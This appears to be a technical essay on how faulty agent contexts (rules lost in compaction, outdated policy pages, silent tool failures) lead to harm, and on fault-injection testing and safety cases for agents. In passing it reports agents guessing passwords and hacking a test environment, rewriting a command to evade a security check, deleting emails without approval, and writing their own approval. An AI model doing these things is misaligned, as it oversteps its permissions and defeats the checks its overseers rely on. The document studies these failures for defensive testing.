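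A change in July affected safety more directly, although it did not alter the context in the same way. Alders (2026) found that a version of Claude Code released on 1 July let the agent continue if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds. Like the deletion of old reasoning, this change was meant to save time and took effect when the user was away.

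## Why tests of the model miss these failures

While Claude Code was losing its reasoning in spring 2026, a customer who tested the same models directly through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's post-mortem, the API was unaffected because the faults were in the products built on it. The other cases also involve a faulty context, but they differ in whether the model could have detected the fault and in how it was discovered.

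| Case | What was wrong with the context | Could the model have noticed? | What revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tests by Joren and colleagues | It lacked a necessary fact | Often, since the text did not contain the answer | Checking each context for sufficiency |
| Amazon's wiki | A page was out of date | Unclear, because the context is not public | An incident at the online store |
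| Reversed facts, tested by Ahmed and colleagues | A document had expired | Only if it knew the new rule or saw an end date | Comparing answers with and without the document |
| Yue's inbox | A summary probably lost the instruction to wait | No, if the summary omitted it | The user saw the agent deleting emails |
| Chen's summaries | A rule was missing | No | Restoring the rule to the same summary |
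| Missing images, tested by Asadi and colleagues | The picture never arrived | Yes | Researchers left the images out on purpose |
| Grok on X | Retired instructions had returned | Partly, since the worst replies went far beyond them | Offensive public posts |
| Claude Code | Earlier reasoning was gone | Probably not | Complaints from users |

In the experiments, the researchers knew about the fault because they had created it or looked for it. In the four real incidents, people saw bad results and then searched for a cause. As far as the published accounts show, no test of the model gave the first warning in any of these incidents.

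A tester can easily find out how a model responds to a missing image by leaving one out. This method works less well for a rule lost from a summary, because the tester couldn't fairly mark the model down for acting on a summary that omits the rule.

### How often the context is wrong, and what happens then

At the moment an agent acts, its context is in some state, such as "correct", "rule missing" or "policy outdated". If the states don't overlap and cover every possibility, then

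P(harm) = Σ P(s) × P(harm | s)

where the sum runs over all the states s. P(s) is how often the context is in that state, and P(harm | s) is how often the agent then does harm. The first factor depends mainly on the harness, the documents and the way people use the system. The second depends mainly on the model, although approval checks in the tools lower it too.

A model-level evaluation gives a model prepared inputs and scores its outputs. It usually measures the second factor in only one state, where the context is correct. The result is a good guide to overall risk only if the other states are rare or harmless.

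Chen's experiment provides numbers for both factors. A separate model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 contexts that kept it and in 38% of the 315 that had lost it. The overall rate is

(90/405) × 0% + (315/405) × 38% ≈ 30%

An evaluation that always supplied the rule would have measured a failure rate of 0%. Running it on ten times as many prepared contexts would have made that estimate more precise but no closer to 30%.

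This 30% is not a rate to expect in deployment, because the 405 contexts, which come from five models, combine ordinary compaction with two kinds of attack. One attack crowds out the rule with bulk text, and the other plants an instruction for the summariser to omit the rule. The limits of Chen's main experiment, such as its very short summaries, also apply here. That experiment also produced a figure of 30%, but it measures something different because it covers seven models and only ordinary compaction.

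The judge's labels are also imperfect. A simple keyword check agreed with them in 83% of the cases both covered. Across all seven models, the keyword check gave violation rates of 1% with the rule, 43% without it, and about 28% overall.

A real company's rate could be far lower. Suppose its harness loses a rule in 2% of sessions, 10% of sessions include a request that the rule forbids, and the agent carries out such a request 38% of the time when the rule is missing. If losing the rule and receiving such a request are independent, the rate is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.38, or about 76 violations in 100,000 sessions. The company might tolerate that for a rule about the language of emails but not for a limit on payments. A test that always supplies the rule would miss the problem with either rule.

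Long tasks give faults more chances to occur because the harness assembles a new context at every step. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a faulty context, about 22% of 50-step sessions would include at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Many real faults are not independent, so the errors would be concentrated in fewer sessions. For example, an outdated page affects every question about its subject.

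The two factors also can't be fully separated into one for the harness and one for the model, because a model usually writes the summaries. The harness still affects what the summaries keep. As Chen tightened the word limit, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Five blind spots

Most tests use complete, prepared inputs, so they don't measure how the model behaves when its context is faulty. This is reasonable, because a question without enough information is an unfair measure of ability. Before testing Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of 71 physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 that reviewers had flagged as underspecified, ambiguous or misprinted. The corrections make the score a better measure of physics ability, but experts don't correct users' questions first. Chen notes that benchmarks also rarely test the organisation-specific rules that compaction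 damages most, and instead concentrate on norms that models learn in training as well.

Some faults appear only in a long session or after a particular sequence of events, so short tests miss them. Yue's toy inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, and even a long test of Claude Code would have missed its fault unless the test included an hour's break.

The tested harness or prompt may also differ from the released one. Chen ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with memory components from three widely used agent frameworks, 20 times each. The model broke the rules in 65% of runs with LangGraph, 95% with LangMem and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages. In a separate comparison of compaction methods, a method that always kept the oldest message led to no violations, because that message contained the rule. A developer who tested with that method and released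 a product with another would have greatly underestimated how often the product breaks the rule.

Even the model can differ from the one the tester meant to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic's software screened each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. When evaluators used Claude Code as the harness, it sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have mistaken Opus 4.8's for Fable 5's.

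A score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Faithfulness scores measure how well the retrieved text supports an answer. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves the expired 30-day policy for one in ten refund questions, and that policy gives the wrong answer each time. An agent that always follows the retrieved text would score 100% for faithfulness but get 10% of the questions wrong. An agent that questioned the expired policy would be right more often but score lower.

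Finally, test results go out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 and made the three harmful changes in March and April, so no test at release could have covered them. The context can also become faulty without any change to the software, as when the shop changed its returns policy but left the old page up. A new model can also make an earlier check obsolete. Anthropic had checked some training environments with older models, which missed ways of cheating that more capable models later found.

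### What existing evaluations do cover

Agent benchmarks test a model together with a harness. CursorBench uses coding tasks typical of real work in the programming tool Cursor and runs them in Cursor's production harness. On FrontierSWE, a set of engineering tasks, the strongest models often spend close to 20 hours on a task. If compaction loses something important during such a run, the score can fall.

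A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent failed because an instruction was lost or because it made a mistake in reasoning. Few benchmarks also include the problems of an ordinary workplace, such as an expired policy page or a user who leaves halfway through a task.

Some evaluations withhold information on purpose. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that started at a login screen but did not give them the login details. Every production Claude model tried to guess the details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 also tried to hack the test environment.

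Anthropic found that its own training encouraged this behaviour. A small share of the training tasks showed a login screen without supplying the login details, and they rewarded models that guessed a common password or created new access keys. Missing inputs during training can therefore make a model respond worse to missing inputs after deployment. In the formula, a fault in the training harness has raised P(harm | s) for every harness that later runs the model.

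Developers also learn from real use. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions to complete a task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, a malfunctioning security check was blocking all of the agent's version-control commands. The agent rewrote a command so that the check wouldn't detect it, but a separate safeguard stopped the command. Few testers would have thought to include a broken security check. However, monitoring internal use can miss faults that affect only customers, as the Claude Code case showed.

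A more careful model reduces harm in any harness. If the agents in Chen's 405 cases had broken lost rules half as often, the overall rate would have fallen from about 30% to 15%. But more caution can only help so much. Suppose two companies use the same agent, and only one forbids emails to outsiders. If a summary drops that rule, the agent may read exactly the same text at both companies. It will then send the email, refuse or ask for confirmation equally often at both, so any extra caution that protects the company with the rule also slows down the one without it. A missing photograph doesn't create this dilemma, because the model can detect that no image is there.

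### What system cards disclose about the harness

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes some benchmarks in more detail than others.

| Benchmark | Harness or set-up |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Code in "bare" mode |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Cursor's production harness |
| FrontierSWE v2 | The benchmark company's own harness |
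| ProgramBench | The benchmark's usual harness, without its six-hour limit |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Versions with and without tools, neither using compaction |
| SWE-bench Pro | No harness named |

These details mostly help readers compare models. Anthropic approves of the latest version of Terminal-Bench partly because differences between harnesses, including their compaction strategies, now affect the results less. That helps someone choosing a model, but a company deploying an agent needs to know about those differences. A score from Claude Code's bare mode may also be a poor guide to how Claude Code performs with a team's own rule files and tools.

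The card also contains evidence that prompts affect safety. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who uses the same model with a different prompt can't assume the same result.

As part of an assessment of biological risk, teams used Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, for difficult scientific work. They reported "significant operational issues", which the model's system card attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In a test of dangerous abilities, a poor harness could therefore make the model look safer than it is, because someone with a better harness might get more out of it.

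Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Elicitation helps estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model. It doesn't show how an ordinary agent behaves when its context is incomplete, because the tester tries to give the model every advantage.

One model can also reach users through many harnesses. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists six distribution channels, including a consumer app, a platform for business agents and an interface for developers who build their own products. Each channel can assemble the context differently, so one set of benchmark scores can't show how the model will behave in all of them.

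### Is safety a property of a model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that safety questions mostly can't be answered by looking at a model alone. They give the example of a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input. To be sure of refusing every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

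Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners. Anthropic's products fit this view to some extent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The essay is mainly about misuse and says its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and other failures. It excludes reliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where it says studying the model makes sense. The example of the patient's missing mole photograph is close to that exception, and models' very different responses to missing images support it.

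The case for fixing the problem outside the model is in one respect stronger for accidents caused by a lost rule than for misuse. An agent that has never seen the ban on outside emails lacks a fact it needs, just like a model that can't see the phishing page. But an attacker hides the phishing page deliberately, whereas the company wants its agent to know the rule and can usually change the harness to supply it.

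The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, still goes too far. They accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also don't consider work on model safety useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

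A model that invents missing images less often than another is safer in any product where uploads sometimes fail, and that difference is a property of the model. But the model's developer can't calculate the total risk from the model's behavior alone, because the risk also depends on how often uploads fail in each product.

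## How to test the whole system

A system-level test runs the model with the harness, documents and tools it will have when deployed. For the shop's refund agent, the test must measure how often the context is wrong and what the agent does when it is wrong. The tester also needs a way to find the cause when a run fails.

### Recording the context and checking retrieval

The harness should save the exact text of every request to the model, along with the reply and the versions of the model, the software and the documents. It should also save any deletions that the API reports, because the saved conversation may not show them. During the Claude Code fault, the calling program kept a full copy of reasoning that Anthropic's servers were deleting. The harness should save each tool result as the tool returned it and as the model received it, so that comparing the two shows what the harness cut.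 These records contain customers' orders and addresses, so the shop must restrict who can read them.

To check retrieval, the tester could write 200 customer questions, note the page that answers each one, and count how often that page reaches the final context. Counting at the search stage would include pages that a reranker or length limit later removes. Some questions should be about orders placed before the policy change, for which the 30-day page is the right source. Others should have no answer in the document store, to test whether the agent says so.

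The answers to the test questions go out of date when the policies change. At Meituan, Jiang and colleagues rebuild their simulated test from the latest business rules, then keep it fixed while comparing models. They score agents on the simulated business records, so a refund counts only if the agent issued it, whatever it told the customer. The shop should also have people read a sample of conversations, because a simulation can mislead. After its first round of training, Meituan's own model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained version, but inspection confirmed more failures in its conversations.

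### Injecting faults

If the old policy reaches the context in 1% of sessions, 1,000 ordinary test sessions will include only about ten examples. Fault injection makes every session informative because the tester introduces the fault deliberately. The tester can leave the old policy page in the document store to test whether the harness keeps it out of the context, or put the page directly into the context to test how the model responds if the harness fails.

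| Fault | How to introduce it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | Leave the 30-day page in the store with a recent "last edited" date | The 60-day page reaches the context and the old one does not |
| Empty result | Make the order tool return nothing but report success | The agent says it cannot find the order and decides nothing |
| Truncated file | Cut an order history in half | The harness marks the cut and the agent fetches the rest |
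| Compaction | Give a standing rule, then fill the session until the harness compacts it | The rule is in the next context and the agent follows it |

Tests for outdated policies should cover the days around a policy change. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that dropped an extra identity check for customers with high credit scores. The new policy could not enter the document store until a person approved it, so the agent kept applying the old one. Internal auditors found the error, which the system's monitoring had missed. The institution now sends affected cases to a human reviewer while a new version awaits approval. The shop could test this by publishing a new policy, delaying its approval and asking the agent for a refund.

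Services that seem to be working can also return empty results. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested commercial search services that agents use as tools. One job-search service accepted "fellowship" as a type of job, but for "internship" it returned no results and a success code. An agent could easily conclude that there were no internships. Among three vendors, 19 of 32 unsuitable values failed silently in this way when only prose described the permitted values, and none did when the permitted values were in a form that software could check.

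To test how the system handles truncation, the tester should try both marked and unmarked cuts, since the model has a fair chance of noticing only the marked ones. Models can miss even those. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that an agent received five calendar events and took them for the complete list, even though the search tool's description included its limit of five results.

Each run with an injected fault needs a matching run on the same input without the fault, as in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026). The tester should also confirm that the fault reached the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found that 55 of its 450 runs with fault injection switched on contained no fault, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Leaving those runs out increased the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

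### What recent fault-injection benchmarks found

Iannillo and colleagues placed their software between agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They based the mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents finished 88% to 97% of tasks, depending on the set-up. A shop that monitored only crashes and unfinished conversations would miss most of the damage.

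The drop may be larger or smaller in other agents. The experiment used only two open models, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, and the larger one lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller. Public bug reports also overrepresent lasting faults, which made up 91% of the mix.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the responses of an agent's tools, then ran the agent again with one response changed. Five agents handled 43 of 50 timeouts properly, but only 25 of 50 outdated values and 21 of 50 empty results, which suggests that silent faults cause more trouble than obvious ones. Most of the models were old, and the researchers wrote the scenarios with faulty data themselves, so they treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

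The method also tests remedies against exactly the same fault. For the weakest agent, based on Llama 3.3, automatically retrying failed calls raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. On outdated values, no remedy tested raised its pass rate above 4 out of 10. Retrying is unlikely to help there, because a second request to an outdated source returns the same outdated value.

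Newer models can still rely on false tool results. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,191 sessions containing faults with retail and airline agents. In one fault, a tool reported that it had changed a customer's flight when it had changed nothing. In the main analysis, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs.

In only 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen evidence against the false report before using it. An agent could discover the fault by looking up the reservation, but in 57 runs it never did. In the other 27, it saw the unchanged reservation only after it had used the report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. The 17 runs clearly fail the conduct test, while the others raise the separate question of whether a careful agent would have checked.

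The results depended on both the model and the interface. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and relied on the report in all 30. In a matched test with four models, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. A tester should therefore record when contrary evidence entered the context as well as how the run ended.

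For another fault, He and colleagues moved the return date of a round trip earlier but left the outbound flight in the same record, so the two dates conflicted. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs, although they had the information to notice the conflict from the start.

### Session length, idle time and the released build

The tester should run sessions that end just before the compaction threshold, just after it, and after several compactions. To test idle time, the tester should leave the refund agent idle for 90 minutes in the middle of a case and then send it at least two messages, because a single message would not have exposed the Claude Code fault.

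Waiting 90 minutes for every test is impractical. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests that replace the clock with a fake one and the model with scripted replies, so that minutes of retries take milliseconds. These tests check only the harness, but they are fast enough to run after every code change. The paper also warns that two components set to different time zones can have different dates around midnight. For the shop, that could determine whether a refund requested on the last permitted day is approved.

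Fast tests also miss some faults. The paper reports that its unit tests passed while the installed application did not work correctly. In one case, the fake clock hid a real wait. In others, the tests lacked a hosting setting, or the released build ran on a different runtime (the software that executes the program). Some tests must therefore use the released build, the real model and a real 90-minute break. These can run in parallel overnight.

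Generating more tests automatically is unlikely to close these gaps soon. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) tried three ways of generating tests on past harness bugs that the projects' own tests could not expose. The best method found 5 of 34 such bugs in SWE-agent, PR-Agent and RD-Agent.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the refund agent passes all 100 runs with an outdated policy. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

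(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%. At that rate, the agent would mishandle about 300 of every 10,000 requests where the fault occurs. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

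The rule applies to each fault separately. If the tester divides 100 clean runs equally among four faults, the bound for each is about 12%. Repeating the same few cases also weakens the result. If the tester asks 20 questions five times each, the outcome may depend almost entirely on the question. The 100 runs would then provide little more evidence than 20, and the bound would be close to 15%.

Injecting faults also doesn't measure how often they occur in use. The shop has to estimate that from its records of real contexts. By the same rule, if a reviewer finds no outdated policy in 300 randomly chosen contexts, the shop can rule out only rates above about 1%.

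### From a failure to its cause

Suppose a long session ends in a wrong refusal, and its record contains both the old policy page and a compaction. The transcript alone can't show which one led to the refusal, and models are poor at identifying the decisive step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the best models identified it from logs only 14.2% of the time.

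Counting such labels over many transcripts does not solve the problem, because a source may appear in most failures only because it appears in most sessions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) examined a large set of attacks on agents. The harmful text arrived in a response from an online service, rather than in a local file, in 84.9% of the unsafe outcomes, but also in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the two routes. In the same way, an old policy page that appears in 85% of the shop's failed sessions may be harmless if it also appears in 85% of the successful ones.

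Establishing a cause therefore requires an experiment like the repair test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change a tester can make to the history the agent sees. For the refund agent, they would work as follows.

| Change to the history | In the refund case | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct the agent's earlier statement that the limit is 30 days | Whether that error led to the refusal |
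| Change the apparent source | Present the same statement as a tool result instead of the agent's own words | Whether the agent gives its own statements special trust |
| Substitute harmless text of equal length | Replace earlier customers' cases with routine ones | Whether length alone causes the failure |
| Insert an error | Add the old page, or a summary, to a session that had neither | Whether the fault is enough to cause a refusal |

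The second kind can have a large effect. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it seemed to be their own thought.

An experiment that doesn't run the agent again is weaker. Bonagiri and colleagues replace one step of a failed run with a corrected version and check whether the outcome changes. On three of their four benchmarks, however, they had a model predict the new outcome instead of running the software, so much of the uncertainty of reading transcripts remains. They also blame a step if any of three replacements leads to success. If an agent would succeed in 30% of reruns by luck, at least one of three reruns would succeed about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so they would often blame a harmless step.

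### Checking the restored state

These experiments also depend on restoring the saved moment accurately. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restart test, copies that lacked the random number generator's position still had the same hash (a short code computed from the data) as the saved state. Even when simulated tools failed only 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 states diverged from the live run.

Five copies of the same state always matched one another, even when all five differed from the live run. A tester who compared only the copies would have wrongly approved them, so tests need at least one comparison with the live run or a separate reconstruction of it.

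The final grade didn't change in any of these runs, because the scripted agent kept retrying until its calls succeeded. Comparing only the grades would have hidden the problem. For the refund agent, the tester should compare the sequence of tool results and the contents of the order system as well as the final decision.

Even a perfect match in all 24 states is limited evidence. If the states were a random sample, a perfect match would rule out only divergence rates above about 12%, by the 3/n rule. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a limit of 14% because they use a two-sided interval. However, they chose their states to cover particular combinations of conditions rather than at random.

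### Comparing runs before and after compaction

Two studies from 2026 apply this kind of experiment to compaction. Each restores the agent's environment to its state at the moment of compaction, then runs the agent from there several times with the original history and several times with the summary.

The first paper, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), examined 590 compaction points in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It used 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. With the summary, agents made about one more blocked or failed action on their first step in every nine continuations (0.108 per continuation). They also repeated earlier tool calls more often.

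The researchers rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded actions. They confirmed that both sides used the same actions but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, did not check that the resulting states matched. This is probably a minor weakness here, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in their own small tests of AppWorld.

In September, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, followed each continuation to the end of the task. They measured the damage at each compaction point as

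H = (success rate with the original history) − (success rate with the summary)

Researchers continued tasks from 197 points, running nine continuations with compaction and nine without it at each point. Compaction made the rest of the task longer at 151 points, but by more than five steps at only 12. It reduced the success rate at 47 points, but by more than 50 percentage points at only 11. Some of those 11 large drops may be due to chance, because nine runs of each kind give only a rough estimate. Even if every true success rate were 50% and compaction had no effect, about three points would show a drop that large. The other large drops are probably real.

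The 15 failed runs contained 67 compaction points, 43 of which had no measured effect on success. In successful runs, 27 points reduced the chance of success, but the agent still finished the task. Blaming whichever compaction came before a failure would therefore often be wrong, and studying only failures would miss many bad summaries.

Knowing which points do damage also helps in fixing the summarising prompt. The researchers showed a model the contexts and continuations from harmful points and had it revise the prompt. With the revised prompts, the agents performed nearly as well as they did without compaction. Both studies measured progress on tasks, not obedience to rules, so the shop would need its own score, such as whether the agent still checks a policy's date before refusing a refund.

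### Finding the faulty step in a series of searches

A retrieval fault is harder to locate when an agent searches several times, because one bad result changes what the agent searches for next. If the refund agent retrieves the wrong order and then looks up the policy on that order's product, the second search may work correctly and still return the policy for the wrong product.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested how well various methods find the original fault. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that needed three linked facts, inserted an empty, irrelevant, false or outdated result at one step, and then let the agent continue normally. One method, which looks for the first step whose results lack the words of the correct answer, found 91% of the faults inserted at the first step and none of those inserted at the second or third. The method could hardly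 tell where a fault was, since it blamed the first step in 96% of all failures.

The other two methods were a model that read the transcript and a probe that repaired one search while leaving the rest unchanged. When the fault was at the second or third step, they identified the right step only 25% to 48% of the time, and a random guess among three steps would be right about a third of the time. The samples were small, with 36 failures at the second step and 21 at the third. All these methods also had the correct answer to the question, which an engineer investigating a live failure may not have.

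In a larger test, the researchers changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document. For 51 failures that began at the second step, the transcript reader identified that step 49% of the time and the probe 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. A version of the probe that let the agent redo all its later searches was right only 14% of the time. This is probably because it tries the earliest step first, and restarting there gives the agent another chance at everything that follows, so the agent may succeed even if the first step didn't cause the failure.

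For the shop, checking each search as it happens is more reliable than working backwards from a wrong answer. With the record of every context, the tester can judge whether each search returned the information it was meant to find. If several steps look suspicious, the tester can repair them one at a time and compare the results with those of restarts that change nothing.

### Costs and limits

Many teams use a model hosted by another company, and such a model may not give the same reply to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the replies differed in all four comparable pairs. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the hosted model's settings allowed random variation, but testers can't assume that a hosted model will replay a conversation word for word.

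The tester can instead compare rates by continuing from the same point many times with the original context and many times with the corrected one. If the agent refuses the refund in 90% of runs with the old policy page and 40% with the new one, 20 runs of each kind are usually enough to detect the difference. If the rate falls only from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

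The September study's comparison at 197 compaction points required 3,546 continuations. Min and colleagues use fewer in their prompt-revision method by running one pair of continuations at every point, a second pair at the worst-looking half, and a third at the worst half of those. For 197 points, that would take about 690 continuations. However, this approach can miss harmful points, because a point that halves the success rate will often look harmless in its first pair.

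The replay method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* takes even less compute, because it samples only the agent's next decision and doesn't carry it out. That may be enough to learn whether the refund agent refuses immediately, but it would miss a summary that causes problems that appear ten steps later.

Mazumder and Lia warn that even the clean run in their method makes real tool calls, so the shop should use a copy of its order system that can't pay customers or send emails. Their software injects one fault at a time, so it would miss failures that need two faults in the same session, such as an outdated policy and the loss of the rule about checking dates. The shop should add such combinations to its tests when they appear in its records.

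## A safety case that covers the context: a worked example

Tests of the whole system produce failure rates and logs, but someone still has to decide whether those results justify using the agent for real work. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The case starts with a claim about an outcome, such as "this agent deletes no email without approval", and breaks it into smaller claims that each need evidence. It must also state the conditions under which it holds.

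The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer. A list of test results is not enough, because it doesn't explain why those results mean the system is safe.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases have since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a manager or regulator then decides.

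*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls a system safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life or significant property damage. An email agent will rarely meet that definition, so a safety case of a few pages may be enough.

### Four claims about an email agent

Suppose a company wants to give its employees an agent that tidies their inboxes. The agent may label and archive emails, but it must not delete any without the mailbox owner's approval. The top claim of the safety case is that the agent deletes nothing without that approval. The case applies to one version each of the model, the harness and the email tool, because a change to any of them could make the evidence out of date.

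| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: the rule reaches the model | The saved text of every request | A request without the rule |
| Retention: the rule stays in force after compaction | Contexts saved after one, two and many compactions | A context in which the rule is missing, weaker or attached to another mailbox |
| Compliance: the model obeys the rule when it is present | Long sessions in which deleting emails would be tempting | More unapproved attempts than the stated limit allows |
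| Tool check: the email tool refuses unapproved deletions, whatever the model says | Direct tests of the tool, a review of its code, and the mail server's log | One deletion in the log without a matching approval |

A program can check delivery by looking for the exact wording of the rule in each request. It should do this in live sessions as well as tests, since a rule file may load on the tester's computer but not on an employee's. The same program can check retention if the harness pins the rule, but if a summariser rewrites it, someone has to compare what the original and rewritten versions permit.

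No number of clean runs would show that the model never breaks the rule, so the safety case can only make a claim about how often it does. The company should set a limit on that rate before testing, or it may be tempted to choose one that the results meet.

The tool check is easier to test because it is ordinary code. Without running a model, a tester can send the tool thousands of requests, some with no approval, some with an expired one, and some with an approval for a different email. The reviewer can also read the code. The mail server writes its log independently of the harness, so the log will include a deletion that the harness failed to record.

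### Why the tool check carries most weight

Delivery, retention and compliance form a chain, and a break anywhere in it can lead the model to attempt an unapproved deletion. If the tool check holds, the attempt fails. The risk per session is

P(unapproved deletion) = P(attempt) × P(tool allows it | attempt)

and the probability of an attempt is

P(attempt) = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Here m is the share of sessions in which the rule is missing, a is how often the model attempts an unapproved deletion without the rule, and b is how often it does so with the rule.

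In the inbox experiment modelled on Summer Yue's deleted emails, the model attempted an unapproved deletion 37% of the time when the rule was missing from its context. Suppose the same rate applies to the company's agent, its harness loses the rule in 6% of sessions, and its model breaks a visible rule 1% of the time. The agent would then attempt an unapproved deletion in about 316 of every 10,000 sessions. Halving both the 6% and the 1% would reduce this to about 160. Even with no improvement to the context or the model, a deletion tool that wrongly allowed only one in 1,000 of these attempts would reduce actual unapproved deletions to about 0.3 per 10,000 sessions.

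This advantage disappears if one fault can both cause the attempt and get it past the tool. Suppose the tool deletes emails whenever the model reports that the owner has approved. A summary that wrongly records an approval would then lead the model to attempt the deletion and the tool to allow it. In one session of the inbox experiment, the model itself wrote something resembling the user's approval. The approval should therefore come from a button that only the owner can press, and the tool should read the record of that click directly.

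The case also needs a claim that every way to delete an email goes through the tool's check. Yue's agent could run commands on her computer, and a check inside one email tool might not stop a command that contacts the mail server directly. An agent could also create a filter that deletes incoming messages, or move emails to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. The best evidence for the claim would be that the agent's own account has no permission to delete anything.

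The claims about the context still matter. An agent that has lost the rule may keep requesting deletions until its owner approves them without looking. Many rules also have no equivalent of the tool check that can refuse a deletion. For example, code can't easily enforce a rule that replies to customers must be accurate.

### A correct decision from incomplete information

Before the tool allows a deletion, it must check who owns the mailbox, which emails the owner approved for deletion, and whether that approval is still valid. Other software has to supply these facts, so a permission check can receive incomplete or outdated information, just as a model can.

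OpenAI's emergency stop has a small delay of this kind. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a central control that stops the output of OpenAI's research models within 35 seconds of an order. The delay comes from a cache in the software that checks whether a job may run the model, so a job can continue on a withdrawn permission for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

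Missing information is harder to detect than a short delay. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, describe an action that needs permission under two policies. Policy A permits it and policy B forbids it, but the software that collects the policies supplies only A. The policy engine, which is the program that applies the policies, correctly answers "allow". In simplified notation,

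Eval(c, {A}) = ALLOW ⇏ c may proceed

where c is the proposed action and the struck-through arrow means "does not imply".

The same thing could happen to the email agent. Suppose an employee approves the deletion of 40 old emails, and one of them is under a legal hold, meaning the company must keep it for a court case. The list of legal holds is in another system, and the harness never fetches it. The tool finds a valid approval and deletes all 40. The top claim is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose approval the agent needs, and the owner's approval is not enough for an email under a legal hold.

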